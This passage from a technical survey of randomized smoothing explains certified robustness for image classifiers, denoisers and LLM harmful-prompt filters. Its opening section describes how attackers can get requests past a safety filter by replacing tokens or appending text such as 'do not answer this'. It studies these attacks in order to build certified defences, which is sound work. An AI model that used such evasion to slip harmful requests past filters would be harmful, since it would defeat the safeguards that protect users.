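With a low masking rate, this holds for any k smaller than m, as long as q^k is not close to the threshold. The smoothed score must then be very high. At a masking rate of 0.1, a score of 0.99 certifies one replaced token, 0.999 certifies two and 0.9999 certifies three.

At this rate, the average certificate on 50 harmful requests was 2.00 replaced tokens with GPT-4o as the filter, 1.82 with Llama-3-8B and 1.00 with Vicuna-7B. The researchers also marked the fewest tokens that an attacker would have to change to remove the harmful meaning. By their count, a filter that followed the meaning exactly could be robust to 2.12 changes on average. When GPT-4o filled in the gaps for the Llama filter, the average certificate rose to 2.76, probably because GPT-4o restored harmful content that was no longer in the text.

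More masking made these certificates smaller, unlike those for reviews and spam. For the Llama filter, the average certificate fell from 1.82 tokens at a masking rate of 0.1 to 0.94 at 0.5 and 0.12 at 0.9. Repeating each request five times gave the filter more information and raised the average at a rate of 0.25 from 1.44 to 6.84. No certificate at that rate could exceed 7 tokens, because 0.25^8 is below the threshold.

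The researchers chose the low threshold by masking harmless prompts 100,000 times each. The filter flagged none of the copies, which gives 99 percent confidence that the true rate of flagged copies for each prompt is below 0.000046. Since the threshold was fitted to these prompts, the test does not show how often the filter would block other harmless requests. Because the threshold is so low, a deployed filter would also need tens of thousands of runs per request to determine whether a score lies above it. But raising the threshold to 0.01 reduced the average certificate across three filters from 1.64 tokens to 0.89, and raising it to 0.1 reduced the average to zero.

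Attackers can also append text to a request. To defend against this, the researchers left the first ten tokens unmasked and masked later tokens at different rates. The average certificate rose from 6.6 tokens at a masking rate of 0.25 to 12.4 at 0.5, and became unlimited at 1, where all of the attacker's text is masked. At that rate, the filter also misses an added "do not answer this", which could make the request harmless.

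### Images and text together

A harmless photograph and a harmless caption can be offensive together. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies models that take both as input, but only against changes to the image. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows an attacker to change the image by an L2 distance of r and the text by k tokens at once. Its smoothed model adds Gaussian noise to the image, independently replaces random tokens with others from the vocabulary, and averages the filter's output over both kinds of noise.

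The joint certificate applies the Neyman–Pearson argument to the text and image as a pair, because separate certificates would each use up the same margin and so cannot simply be combined. The two kinds of noise are independent, so the density ratio for a noisy pair is the product of its text and image ratios. The worst-case base classifier outputs 1 wherever this product is below some cutoff.

The calculation is simplest with masking. Copies that show a replaced word make up a share 1 − q^k of the original's noisy copies and never arise from the attacked text. The worst classifier outputs 1 on all of them, and the attack removes that part of the score. On the remaining copies, the worst classifier is a half-space in the image, as before. The smoothed score after the attack is therefore at least

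q^k Φ( Φ⁻¹( (p − 1 + q^k)/q^k ) − r/σ )

With k = 0 this is the Gaussian certificate, and with r = 0 it is the masking certificate. For a smoothed score of 0.99, a masking rate of 0.9 and a threshold of one half, the certified image radius shrinks as the text budget grows:

| Replaced tokens | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified image radius | 2.33σ | 2.15σ | 1.72σ | 1.10σ | 0.52σ | none |

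Separate certificates would give 2.33σ for the image and six tokens for the text, but the two do not hold at the same time. Random replacement has no short formula for the cutoff, so Delattre and colleagues compute it numerically. They prefer replacement because they expect it to give stronger certificates. However, Chen and colleagues prove that, at equal smoothed scores, its advantage over masking shrinks to zero as the vocabulary grows.

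The certificate guarantees that an unsafe pair's score stays above the decision threshold. A lower threshold certifies more pairs and larger changes, but it requires less evidence of harm after the attack. For the image alone, with a score of 0.99, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.000046, the value used in the experiments, increases the radius from 2.33σ to 6.24σ. The main experiments included only pairs that the original filter labelled unsafe, so they do not measure how many harmless pairs the smoothed filter would block.

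The researchers built 400 such pairs from a collection of hateful memes, keeping those whose image and text each passed the filter alone. They report averages for the roughly 100 pairs where at least one method gave a useful certificate, so the averages are higher than they would be for all 400. Against appended text, the joint method certified an image radius of 3.76 with one added token, compared with 3.99 for an image-only certificate. Its average text budget was 3.07 tokens, versus 3.26 for text alone. If the attacker could replace tokens anywhere, the text budget fell to 0.33, versus 1.02 for text alone.

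The rate of random replacement in the appended region involved a second trade-off:

| Replacement rate | Pairs certified | Average certified text budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 2.29 tokens |
| 0.25 | 71% | 3.07 tokens |
| 0.5 | 59% | 4.00 tokens |
| 1 | 41% | 8.00 tokens |

All four unrounded percentages are multiples of one seventeenth, so the sample may have been as small as 17 pairs.

Noise in the original caption caused most of the loss in accuracy. With no image noise, replacing a quarter of the tokens throughout the text reduced accuracy from 100 to 32 percent, while replacing a quarter of only the appended tokens reduced it to 95 percent. Accuracy was 92 percent with Gaussian noise of 0.5 on the image, followed by a denoiser.

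Delattre and colleagues also tried dropping half of the words and half of the image patches at random. The average unsafe score fell from 1.00 to 0.12, which is consistent with a label that depends on a particular word and a particular part of the image both being kept. They report that no pair passed the threshold. But 0.12 is far above 0.000046, so they must have applied a much stricter threshold here than to their own method.

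## Training or denoising so that the model tolerates the noise

A useful certificate needs a base classifier that gives mostly the same, correct answer on noisy copies of an input, but an ordinary network does not do this. *Denoised Smoothing* reports that smoothing an unmodified standard ImageNet network with Gaussian noise gave 12 percent clean accuracy and 4 percent certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5. A network of the same design trained with Gaussian noise reached 70 and 52 percent.

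Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) broke this failure down by class in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, again using networks trained without noise. The entries are accuracies in percent.

| Noise level σ | CIFAR-10: worst class | median class | best class | ImageNet: median class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 91 | 96 | 78 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 15 | 100 | 52 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0 |

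At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one class had 98 percent accuracy and more than three quarters of the classes had zero. The network probably gave nearly every noisy copy the same label whatever the picture showed, and such an answer is easy to certify. In the CIFAR-10 tests of *Denoised Smoothing*, the unmodified network classified 10 percent of the images correctly after smoothing, and 7 percent were both correctly labeled and certified at a radius of 0.25. If the other images got the same label, many of them were certified for a wrong answer that the original network would not have given.

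### Which model the smoothed score follows

The usual remedy is the one Cohen and colleagues used. They added fresh Gaussian noise to every training image, kept the true label and trained the network on the result. This brings a third model into the comparison. Let f be the network first deployed, h the network retrained with noise, and g the average of h. Then

|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ |g(x) − h(x)| + |h(x) − f(x)|

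A high smoothed score shows that h answers consistently on noisy copies of x. It says nothing about the second term, because noise training fits the true labels and never consults f. The smoothed score can therefore be close to h and far from f, and an owner who trusts f has to test the new model from the start. (Even the first term needs checking. A network trained only on noisy images may respond oddly to a clean one.)

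Much of the change in behaviour seems to come from the retraining. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) attacked noise-trained networks with and without averaging on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, MNIST and a German traffic-sign dataset. At low noise levels, the networks without averaging withstood attacks about as well as those with it. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of model faced different attacks, but it suggests that averaging mainly added the proof of robustness.

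### What noise training costs

Gao and colleagues also offer a theory of the lost accuracy. In their model, a noise-trained classifier labels each point by a vote of the training images, with each image's vote weighted by the noise density at its distance from the point. An image whose label no other image shares keeps that label only if its own vote outweighs all the others combined. They prove that the classifier can reproduce every possible labelling of the training images up to a threshold noise level, above which some labellings are lost.

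A rough calculation puts this threshold far above ordinary noise levels for a typical image. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so two unrelated images are about 16 apart. If all 49,999 other training images were 16 away, their combined vote would win only for σ above about 3.4. An image with several close neighbours from other classes has a lower threshold, but probably few images have one below 0.5. Noise at common levels probably lowers accuracy simply because it hides details the network needs.

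Their experiment with random labels shows that training with noise limits what a network can learn. They gave MNIST images random labels and trained a new network in each of 30 trials. Without noise, the networks memorised every label. Accuracy on the training images fell as the noise increased, and smoothing lowered it further.

The losses are unequal across classes. Mohapatra and colleagues trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 networks at the same noise level. (The falling accuracy on cats that Súkeník and colleagues cite comes from these tests.)

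| Noise level σ | Worst class, % | Best class, % | Average radius, errors as zero | Average radius, correct images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 42.4 | 81.9 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 20.8 | 72.8 | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3.0 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The last column rises throughout, so reporting only the radius of correct predictions would make σ = 3.0 look best, even though the smoothed model misclassifies almost every image of one class at that noise level.

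Mohapatra and colleagues trace the imbalance to shrinking decision regions. Suppose there are two classes and one occupies a convex region. That region lies on one side of a plane through any point on its boundary, so at most half of the noise around that point lands inside. The smoothed boundary therefore either stays in place or moves inwards. For a region shaped like a quarter of a plane, the corner moves inwards by 0.77σ. A class that occupies small or pointed regions loses part of them to a class that surrounds it.

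Training with noise does not always fix this, and it can introduce a bias of its own. Mohapatra and colleagues prove this with a one-dimensional example. Class 1 has half of the data, all at 0. Class 2 has the other half, with 40 percent of all the data at −1 and 10 percent at 20. With training noise of σ = 2, the relative density at −1 is 0.44 for class 1 and 0.40 for class 2, so the best possible noise-trained classifier labels −1 as class 1. Smoothing with the same noise does not change that label, so accuracy on class 2 is 20 percent. An ordinary classifier with boundaries halfway between the groups would label all three correctly, even after smoothing.

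Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, find that whether noise training helps depends on the interference distance, roughly the distance between separate regions of the same class. Suppose inputs from 0 to 4 and from 5 to 9 belong to class 1, everything else belongs to class 0, and the smoothing noise is uniform between −8.5 and 8.5. Even for an input near the middle, class 1 covers only 8 of the 17 units the noise reaches, so its score is 0.47 and class 0 wins. The smoothed classifier therefore predicts class 0 everywhere and is wrong on eight ninths of the inputs between 0 and 9.

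Training with noise between −1.5 and 1.5 closes the gap between 4 and 5, because class 1 has the majority around every point in it. Class 1 then covers 9 of the 17 units, which is a majority, and the smoothed classifier is wrong on only one ninth of the inputs. The same training noise would not close a gap 4 units wide and would bring no benefit. Pal and Sulam prove that for some data with widely separated regions, training with noise only does harm, because each region shrinks once in training and again in smoothing.

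Their theorems concern clean accuracy and assume that training finds the best possible classifier. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, some training noise always helped, which suggests that real classes have regions packed closely together. The best training noise level often differed from the smoothing level, so the usual practice of using the same σ for both may lose accuracy. The benefit in the example also makes the classifier less faithful to the original model, since it gains eight units of class 1 by predicting class 1 instead of class 0 in the gap.

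### A denoiser in front of the original model

An alternative is to leave f alone and clean up each noisy copy before f receives it. If D is the denoiser, the smoothed score is

g(x) = E[f(D(x + z))]

The usual Gaussian certificate applies because D and f together form another base classifier. As *Denoised Smoothing* points out, the certificate covers this combination, not f alone. If D recovered x from every noisy copy, g(x) would equal f(x), so any score deviation comes from D's errors in recovering x.

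An ordinary denoiser learns to reproduce the pixels of the clean image. *Denoised Smoothing* also uses a stability objective, which trains the denoiser so that the original model f gives the denoised copy the same label as the clean image. This rewards agreement with f even when f's label is wrong. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, with full access to the classifier, the stability objective led to more certified images than training on pixels did.

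On ImageNet, a denoiser raised clean accuracy from 12 to 60 percent and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4 to 33 percent. When the researchers could see only the classifier's outputs, they trained the denoiser on substitute networks and reached 56 and 31 percent. Both results are well below those of the noise-trained network. The researchers also used the denoiser trained on substitute networks to protect commercial image classifiers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai.

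No denoiser can escape the conflict between closeness and certification altogether. Suppose f gives one image a score of 1 and another a score of 0, and the two are a distance L apart. Gaussian smoothing allows their smoothed scores to differ by at most 2Φ(L/(2σ)) − 1, whatever the base classifier. The score deviations at the two images must therefore add up to at least

2Φ(−L/(2σ))

At σ = 1, the noise distributions around two images overlap by 0.62 if the images are 1 apart, 0.05 if they are 4 apart and 0.00006 if they are 8 apart. Natural images from different classes are usually far apart, so a good denoiser could keep g close to f on them even at a high noise level. But g has to differ from f on adversarial examples, because they lie close to natural images.

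### Diffusion models as denoisers

Diffusion models are image generators that learn to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, so they can serve as denoisers without further training. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put one in front of a standard classifier. Diffusion models are trained on images scaled by √α with added noise of variance 1 − α, where α depends on the diffusion step. Carlini and colleagues therefore choose the step at which (1 − α)/α = σ², multiply the noisy image by √α and run the denoiser once.

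Generating a picture normally takes hundreds of such steps, but a single step works better here. At the first step, the model already has all the information about x that survived the noise. Each later step adds fresh noise, which can only destroy some of that information, so more and more of the picture's content comes from the model instead of x. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* reports that extra steps made the results more variable. A vote among five denoised versions offset this and raised certified accuracy, but lowered clean accuracy.

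The ImageNet classifier was 88.6 percent accurate before smoothing. This figure and the smoothed accuracy limit how often the two models can disagree. Their disagreement rate must be at least the difference between their accuracies, and they agree whenever both are right. The limits below are approximate because Carlini and colleagues tested the smoothed model on a sample of 1,000 images. All entries except σ are percentages.

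| σ | Clean accuracy | Labels that differ from the original model's | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 5.8 to 28.6 | 71.1 at radius 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 11.5 to 34.3 | 54.3 at radius 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 28.6 to 51.4 | 29.5 at radius 2.0 |

At a radius of 0.5, the best earlier method had certified 57 percent. Part of the gain comes from a larger classifier and denoiser trained on more data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of denoising. The advantage shrinks as the noise grows, and at a radius of 3.0 the diffusion method certified 13.1 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for the best noise-trained model.

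Smoothing lowered a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 97.9 to 88.1 percent, so the smoothed model must have labeled about 10 to 14 percent of the images differently from the original. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 63.0 percent. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised the smoothed model's accuracy to 91.2 percent and its certified accuracy to 65.5 percent.

### Evidence lost and evidence invented

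Jeong and Shin distinguish two ways denoised smoothing can fail. One is over-smoothing, in which the noise hides the evidence for the class. A well-behaved denoiser then produces a different image from each noisy copy, so the votes are split among classes and the smoothed score is low. The score deviation is large, but the user can tell from the low score that something is wrong, and the system can abstain or try less noise.

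Over-confidence occurs when the denoiser fills in the same wrong content nearly every time, for instance because it associates a background with a class. If noise hides a small bird against the sky, a denoiser trained on many images of aircraft in such skies might draw an aircraft in almost every copy. The smoothed score for "aircraft" would then be close to 1, with a large certified radius. The proof would be correct, since small changes to the photograph would not alter the answer, but the deviation from a model that correctly classified the bird would also be close to 1.

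Jeong and Shin fine-tune the diffusion model to reduce this. The model learns to restore an image consistently when enough of it remains visible through the noise, and to produce varied results otherwise. Their cascade of noise levels depends on this behaviour, because a confident error at the highest level stops the search before a lower level can correct it.

Less dramatic errors also matter. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, study the mismatch between denoised and natural images. A diffusion model estimates the noise and subtracts it, so with e for the true noise in units of σ and ê for the estimate,

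denoised image = x + σ(e − ê)

Any error in the estimate is multiplied by σ before it reaches the classifier. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew steadily with the noise level, so the classifier receives images that differ from those it was trained on.

Their remedy is to retrain the classifier on the hardest denoised images. For each training image, they draw noise, adjust it in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, denoise the result and train on the true label. On ImageNet, this gave 79 percent clean accuracy and 74 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. The same classifier had 73 and 62 percent without retraining, and 76 and 68 percent with ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images. These figures come from only 100 test images, so the difference in certified accuracy between their method and ordinary fine-tuning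 is six images. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, their method raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 23.0 to 46.6 percent.

Retraining brings back the third model, a classifier that has learned to correct the denoiser's mistakes. The smoothed score now depends on this classifier, and nothing requires it to stay close to the deployed one.

### The figures of 2026

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method that beat all its listed rivals on ImageNet except those that use diffusion models. It ran 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion methods, but they still led that comparison in May 2026. The next table shows the diffusion results alongside two rows from the 2026 comparison by Lin and colleagues, which included no diffusion methods. Each entry is the certified accuracy in percent, with the same model's clean accuracy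 in parentheses.

| Method | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, original classifier (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1 (82.8) | 54.3 (77.1) | 63.0 (88.1) | 32.1 (77.0) |
| Diffusion, retrained classifier (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74 (79) | 64 (79) | 62.8 (75.2) | 46.6 (75.2) |
| Several noise-trained networks combined | 50.1 (61.2) | 39.6 (61.2) | 48.4 (68.8) | 29.5 (68.8) |
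| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (Lin and colleagues) | 58.2 (67.0) | 46.5 (67.0) | 81.1 (85.4) | 75.2 (85.4) |

The classifiers differ in size and training data, so differences of a few points between rows mean little. The table omits the asymmetric noise of Hong and colleagues, whose certificate does not cover a deployed model. The CIFAR-10 figures for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing are much higher than the rest and come from a network trained without any noise.

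### What Laplace-Bridged Smoothing certifies

The method approximates the network as linear, so Gaussian noise on the image becomes approximately Gaussian noise on the raw class scores. It also adds some uncertainty about the weights of the last layer. It then approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1. Finally, it draws 100,000 samples from that distribution, counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability, computes a binomial lower bound and uses the bound as p in the formula σΦ⁻¹(p).

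The Gaussian certificate requires a lower bound on the real network's score under real noise, but the binomial bound covers only the sampling from the Dirichlet distribution. Lin and colleagues prove a theorem about the error, but it compares the Dirichlet distribution with the Gaussian approximation rather than comparing either with the network. The theorem also assumes that the class scores vary little and contains a constant that the method does not compute, so the certified radius includes no allowance for the error.

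Such an allowance could shrink the certified radius considerably. The theorem uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, and by a standard inequality, two distributions with a divergence of 0.02 can differ by at most 0.1 in the probability they assign to an event. A reported score of 0.999 would then guarantee only 0.899, and the radius would fall from 3.09σ to 1.28σ. The allowance would still not cover the error of the linear approximation.

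The results reported for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing show that the error is large in practice. At σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a smoothed score of at least 0.84. On CIFAR-10, the method assigns such a score to the correct class for 81.1 percent of the images. Ordinary sampling at the same σ, with networks trained without noise, certified 6.2 percent at a radius of 0.12, which requires a score of only about 0.6. If both results came from the same network, the claimed lower bound on the score was far too high for about three quarters of the images. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures are 58.2 and 0.4 percent.

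The Gaussian certificate also would not cover a system that used the approximation itself as the classifier, despite its good clean accuracy. The proof requires the score at every point to be an average of one fixed function over noise, but the method builds a new linear function for each input. A certificate computed at the clean image holds for the linear function built there, and an attacked image gets a different one.

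The predicted class is also usually the one with the largest raw score on the unaltered input, so the system mostly repeats the ordinary network's label. It therefore stays close to the original model but inherits its weakness to attacks. Carlini and colleagues note that L2 attacks of size 0.5 often reduce the accuracy of modern classifiers to nearly zero. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reports 81.1 percent at that radius.

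## Averaging probabilities, mixing in the original score, and discarding votes

The network's outputs on the noisy copies can be combined into one score in different ways without changing the network or the noise. A smoothed classifier can average the network's probabilities, or count each copy as one vote for the class with the highest probability. The certified radius for Gaussian noise applies to both methods.

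Suppose the original score is 0.7 and noise leaves it unchanged. Averaging the scores of the noisy copies also gives 0.7, so the score deviation is zero and the certified radius is 0.52σ. With voting, every copy picks the same class and the score rises to 1. The radius is then limited only by the number of copies sampled, and is 3.8σ with 100,000 copies. However, the output no longer shows that the original model was 70 percent confident.

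The average certifies a smaller radius because it doesn't show how the scores are spread. A model that outputs 1 on 70 percent of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest also averages 0.7, and its smoothed label can change when the input moves just over 0.52σ. Unanimous votes exclude that model, because 30 percent of its votes would go to another label.

There are options in between. A network first computes raw class scores called logits, and a function such as softmax turns them into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and at a temperature near zero they become votes. In the example:

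| Temperature | Smoothed score | Score deviation | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.52σ |
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.145 | 1.01σ |
| 0.2 | 0.986 | 0.286 | 2.19σ |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.2998 | 3.53σ |
| near 0 (votes) | 1 | 0.3 | 3.8σ (sampling cap) |

Averaging probabilities can give a score further from the original than voting does. If the original score is 0.9 and noise lowers it to 0.6 on every copy, the average is off by 0.3. Every copy still votes for the same class, so the voted score is 1.0, which is off by 0.1. Averaging and voting can also choose different labels. If 40 percent of the copies score 0.95 and the rest score 0.4, the average is 0.62, but the other class wins the vote by 60 to 40.

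One advantage of averaging is that the average itself can be guaranteed. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) studies the average probability as a measure of confidence. In the example with a score of 0.7, the Gaussian bound guarantees that the average stays above 0.60 under any attack of length 0.25σ. The paper also uses a stricter measure, the average margin, which is a class's lead over its strongest rival on each copy, averaged over all copies. If one class always scores 0.5 and two rivals take turns scoring 0.5 and 0, the average probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but the first class's average margin is zero because one rival always ties it.

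### What a limit on the slope guarantees

The Lipschitz constant L of a score is the most that the score can change per unit of L2 distance. Noise z can then change the score by at most L times its length, so

|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ E|f(x + z) − f(x)| ≤ L E‖z‖ ≤ L σ √d

The last step holds because the average length of the noise cannot exceed its root-mean-square length, σ√d.

For CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, this bound guarantees a deviation of at most 0.1 only if L is at most 0.0072. Two images with brightness between 0 and 1 are at most √d apart, so at any resolution, this classifier's scores for two images would differ by at most 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, which rules out scoring one image 0.9 and another 0.1.

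Useful networks are far steeper. In 2025, Delattre and colleagues estimated a Lipschitz constant near the input of 235 for an ordinary ResNet-110 and 3.8 for one trained with noise of 1.0. With constants this large, the bound on the deviation is far above 1 and gives no information. The model's owner can instead measure the deviation by running the original model once on the clean input and comparing its score with the sampled average.

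A low Lipschitz constant L does make the average easier to estimate. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the variance of the scores across noisy copies is at most σ²L². This limit does not grow with the number of pixels, but it applies only to the spread of the scores, not to their distance from the original score. Suppose the score is 1 at a CIFAR-10 image and falls by 0.02 per unit of distance in every direction. At σ = 0.25, the noisy copies score about 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.0035, so they are all about 0.28 below the original score.

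### Choosing how logits become probabilities

To benefit from low variance, Delattre and colleagues use the empirical Bernstein inequality. It bounds the sampling error by

√(2S ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1))

where S is the measured variance, n the number of copies and α the permitted failure probability. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the allowance is 0.021 for evenly split votes, 0.006 for scores with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.002 for scores that do not vary. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, gives 0.019 in every case.

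Voting gives the largest margins but can increase the variance. Scores that alternate between 0.45 and 0.55 have a standard deviation of 0.05, while the corresponding votes alternate between 0 and 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.5. Sparsemax is a compromise between softmax and voting. It replaces the logits with the nearest set of probabilities that sum to 1, which often sets unlikely classes to exactly zero. Where softmax gives two classes 0.7 and 0.3, sparsemax gives them 0.92 and 0.08.

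For each image, the method of Delattre and colleagues tries softmax, sparsemax and voting at 50 temperatures on a small batch of noisy copies. It keeps the combination with the largest estimated radius and computes the certificate from a fresh batch. The researchers applied it to the diffusion denoiser and classifier of Carlini and colleagues, which normally use votes. The entries are certified accuracies in percent:

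| L2 radius | CIFAR-10: 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | ImageNet: 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 86.7 | 58.3 | 29.9 | 79.9 | 51.6 | 25.5 | 14.0 |
| Combination chosen per image | 88.5 | 60.2 | 32.4 | 80.7 | 53.9 | 27.4 | 14.3 |

The gains are mostly about two points, with almost no extra computation. However, an attacked image may get a different combination from the clean one. The same problem invalidated some certificates with input-dependent noise.

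The failure occurs even if the only options are averaging and voting. Suppose the base score for the first class is 0.95 on one side of a plane and 0.4 on the other. At an input where 38 percent of the noisy copies land on the 0.95 side, the second class wins the vote with a radius of 0.31σ. Averaging favours the first class with a radius of 0.28σ, so the method uses the vote, which has the larger radius, and returns the second class. Moving the input by 0.05σ raises the share on the 0.95 side to 40 percent. Averaging now has the larger radius, so the method returns the first class, even though the input is still well inside the certified radius of 0.31σ. Choosing one combination in advance, on separate images, would make the certificate valid but might reduce the gains.

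### Combining the slope limit with the noise

The 2023 work also combines two limits on how fast the smoothed score can change. Averaging cannot make a score steeper than L, and the noise limits the slope to 0.40/σ. The proof in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* pairs each noise vector with its mirror image in the direction of the attack. The base scores at these two points differ by at most 1, and also by at most L times the distance between them. Averaging the smaller of these limits over all pairs gives

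slope of g ≤ L × P(|Z| < 1/(2Lσ))

where Z is a standard normal variable. A ramp reaches this limit, so the bound is the best possible. It improves most on the separate limits when they are equal, at σ = 0.40/L. The slope limit is then 21 percent lower and the radius derived from it about 26 percent larger.

The researchers tested this on a CIFAR-10 network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 5. At a radius of 0.25, certified accuracy was 27.2 percent using only the network's Lipschitz constant, 28.2 percent using only the noise, and 39.1 percent using the combined bound. At a radius of 0.5, the figures were 9.2, 0 and 13.5 percent. All three certificates divide the margin by a slope limit, so the comparison does not include the stronger Gaussian formula.

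The 2025 certificate of Delattre and colleagues, mentioned earlier for L-infinity attacks, includes the Lipschitz constant in the Gaussian formula. With L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the radius is 18 percent larger for a score just above one half, and this gain shrinks as the score approaches 1.

The researchers estimated these constants by searching for steep directions near each image. The search can miss the steepest one, so they present the improved accuracy curves as approximations. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid upper limit, but for a ResNet-110 with an estimated constant of 19, the product is almost 10 billion. For LiResNet, a network designed to change slowly, the product was 6 and the estimate was 4.8. With L = 6 and σ = 0.12, the radius near one half would provably be about 8 percent larger.

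The same paper improves the certificate for many classes. If the top class scores 0.45 and the runner-up 0.2, bounding the runner-up's score directly certifies a radius of 0.36σ, while assuming the runner-up holds all the remaining probability certifies nothing. But the runner-up's identity is uncertain, so a valid bound must cover every class. Splitting a failure probability of 0.001 equally among ImageNet's 1,000 classes leaves one in a million for each. The researchers use an initial batch to merge unlikely classes into groups, which typically leaves three to five bounds to compute and requires no extra runs of the network.

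### Mixing in the original score

A more direct way to stay close to the original is to add some of its score back:

mixed score = w g(x) + (1 − w) f(x)

The mixed score differs from the original by exactly w times the deviation of g. For the certificate, assume nothing about f under attack, so that its score may fall to 0. The label is then safe as long as w times the attacked smoothed score stays above one half, which means that g must stay above 1/(2w). With Gaussian noise and a smoothed score of p, this gives

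R = σ [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2w))]

With w = 0.8, the smoothed score has to stay above 0.625, and every certified radius shrinks by 0.32σ. If f outputs only labels, the mixture returns the original model's label wherever g is between 1 − 1/(2w) and 1/(2w).

| Weight w on the smoothed score | Radius at a smoothed score of 0.99 | Original label restored for smoothed scores between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33σ | never |
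| 0.9 | 2.19σ | 0.444 and 0.556 |
| 0.8 | 2.01σ | 0.375 and 0.625 |
| 0.6 | 1.36σ | 0.167 and 0.833 |
| 0.5 | none | 0 and 1 |

At w = 0.8, the mixture returns the original model's answer on the inputs where the smoothed model was least confident. These inputs lose their certificates, but their radii were already below 0.32σ. Where the smoothed score is high, the smoothed model's answer still replaces the original's. In the earlier slab example at σ = 0.5, the original score in the middle of the slab is 0 and the smoothed score is 0.98, so the mixed score is 0.78 and the slab still loses its original label.

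Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, mix an accurate standard network with a separate robust one, which gets weight w. They prove that no permitted attack can change the mixed model's label if the robust model's top class leads every other class by at least (1 − w)/w under all such attacks. At w = 0.8 the required lead is 0.25, which again means a score of 0.625 in a two-class problem.

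The paper's own formula for a Gaussian-smoothed robust model is much weaker because it shrinks the scores before applying Φ⁻¹, which loses most of the benefit of a score near 1. With w = 0.8, a score of 0.99 certifies a radius of only 0.81σ instead of 2.01σ, and even a score of 1 certifies only 0.84σ.

This affects Bai and colleagues' certified comparison on CIFAR-10. They mixed a standard network of 98.5 percent clean accuracy with a smoothed one, then compared the mixture with an unmixed smoothed model that had less noise and the same clean accuracy. The unmixed model certified more images under the Gaussian formulas. They suggest that smoothed models are not confident enough under attack to benefit from mixing, but the weak formula is probably part of the reason.

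The main results use robust networks trained on attacked images and report accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks that may change each pixel by up to 8/255. These figures are not certificates. On CIFAR-10, mixing raised the robust model's clean accuracy from 93.3 to 95.2 percent and lowered its accuracy under attack from 70.7 to 68.1 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the mixture's clean accuracy was 85.2 percent, about ten points higher than the robust model's alone, and its accuracy under attack was 38.7 percent, about four points lower.

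Mixing helps because the robust model is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images. For one small robust network, the top class led the next by an average of 0.77 when the network was right under attack and 0.43 when it was wrong on clean images. The standard model has an average lead of 0.98 on the clean images it classifies correctly, so it can correct many of the robust model's mistakes on those images without overturning the robust model's correct answers under attack.

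In these results, another network sets the robust model's weight for each image. An attacker can influence that weight, but a valid certificate needs only a lower limit on it, because a larger weight makes the condition easier to meet. Bai and colleagues kept the weight between 0.96 and 1 for the best CIFAR-10 mixture. They also prove that some choice of weights would make the mixture correct whenever either model is, but the weights in the proof depend on the true label. In practice, a mixture of smaller CIFAR-10 networks gained 6.6 points of clean accuracy and lost 10.3 points of accuracy under attack.

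### Choosing one model for each input

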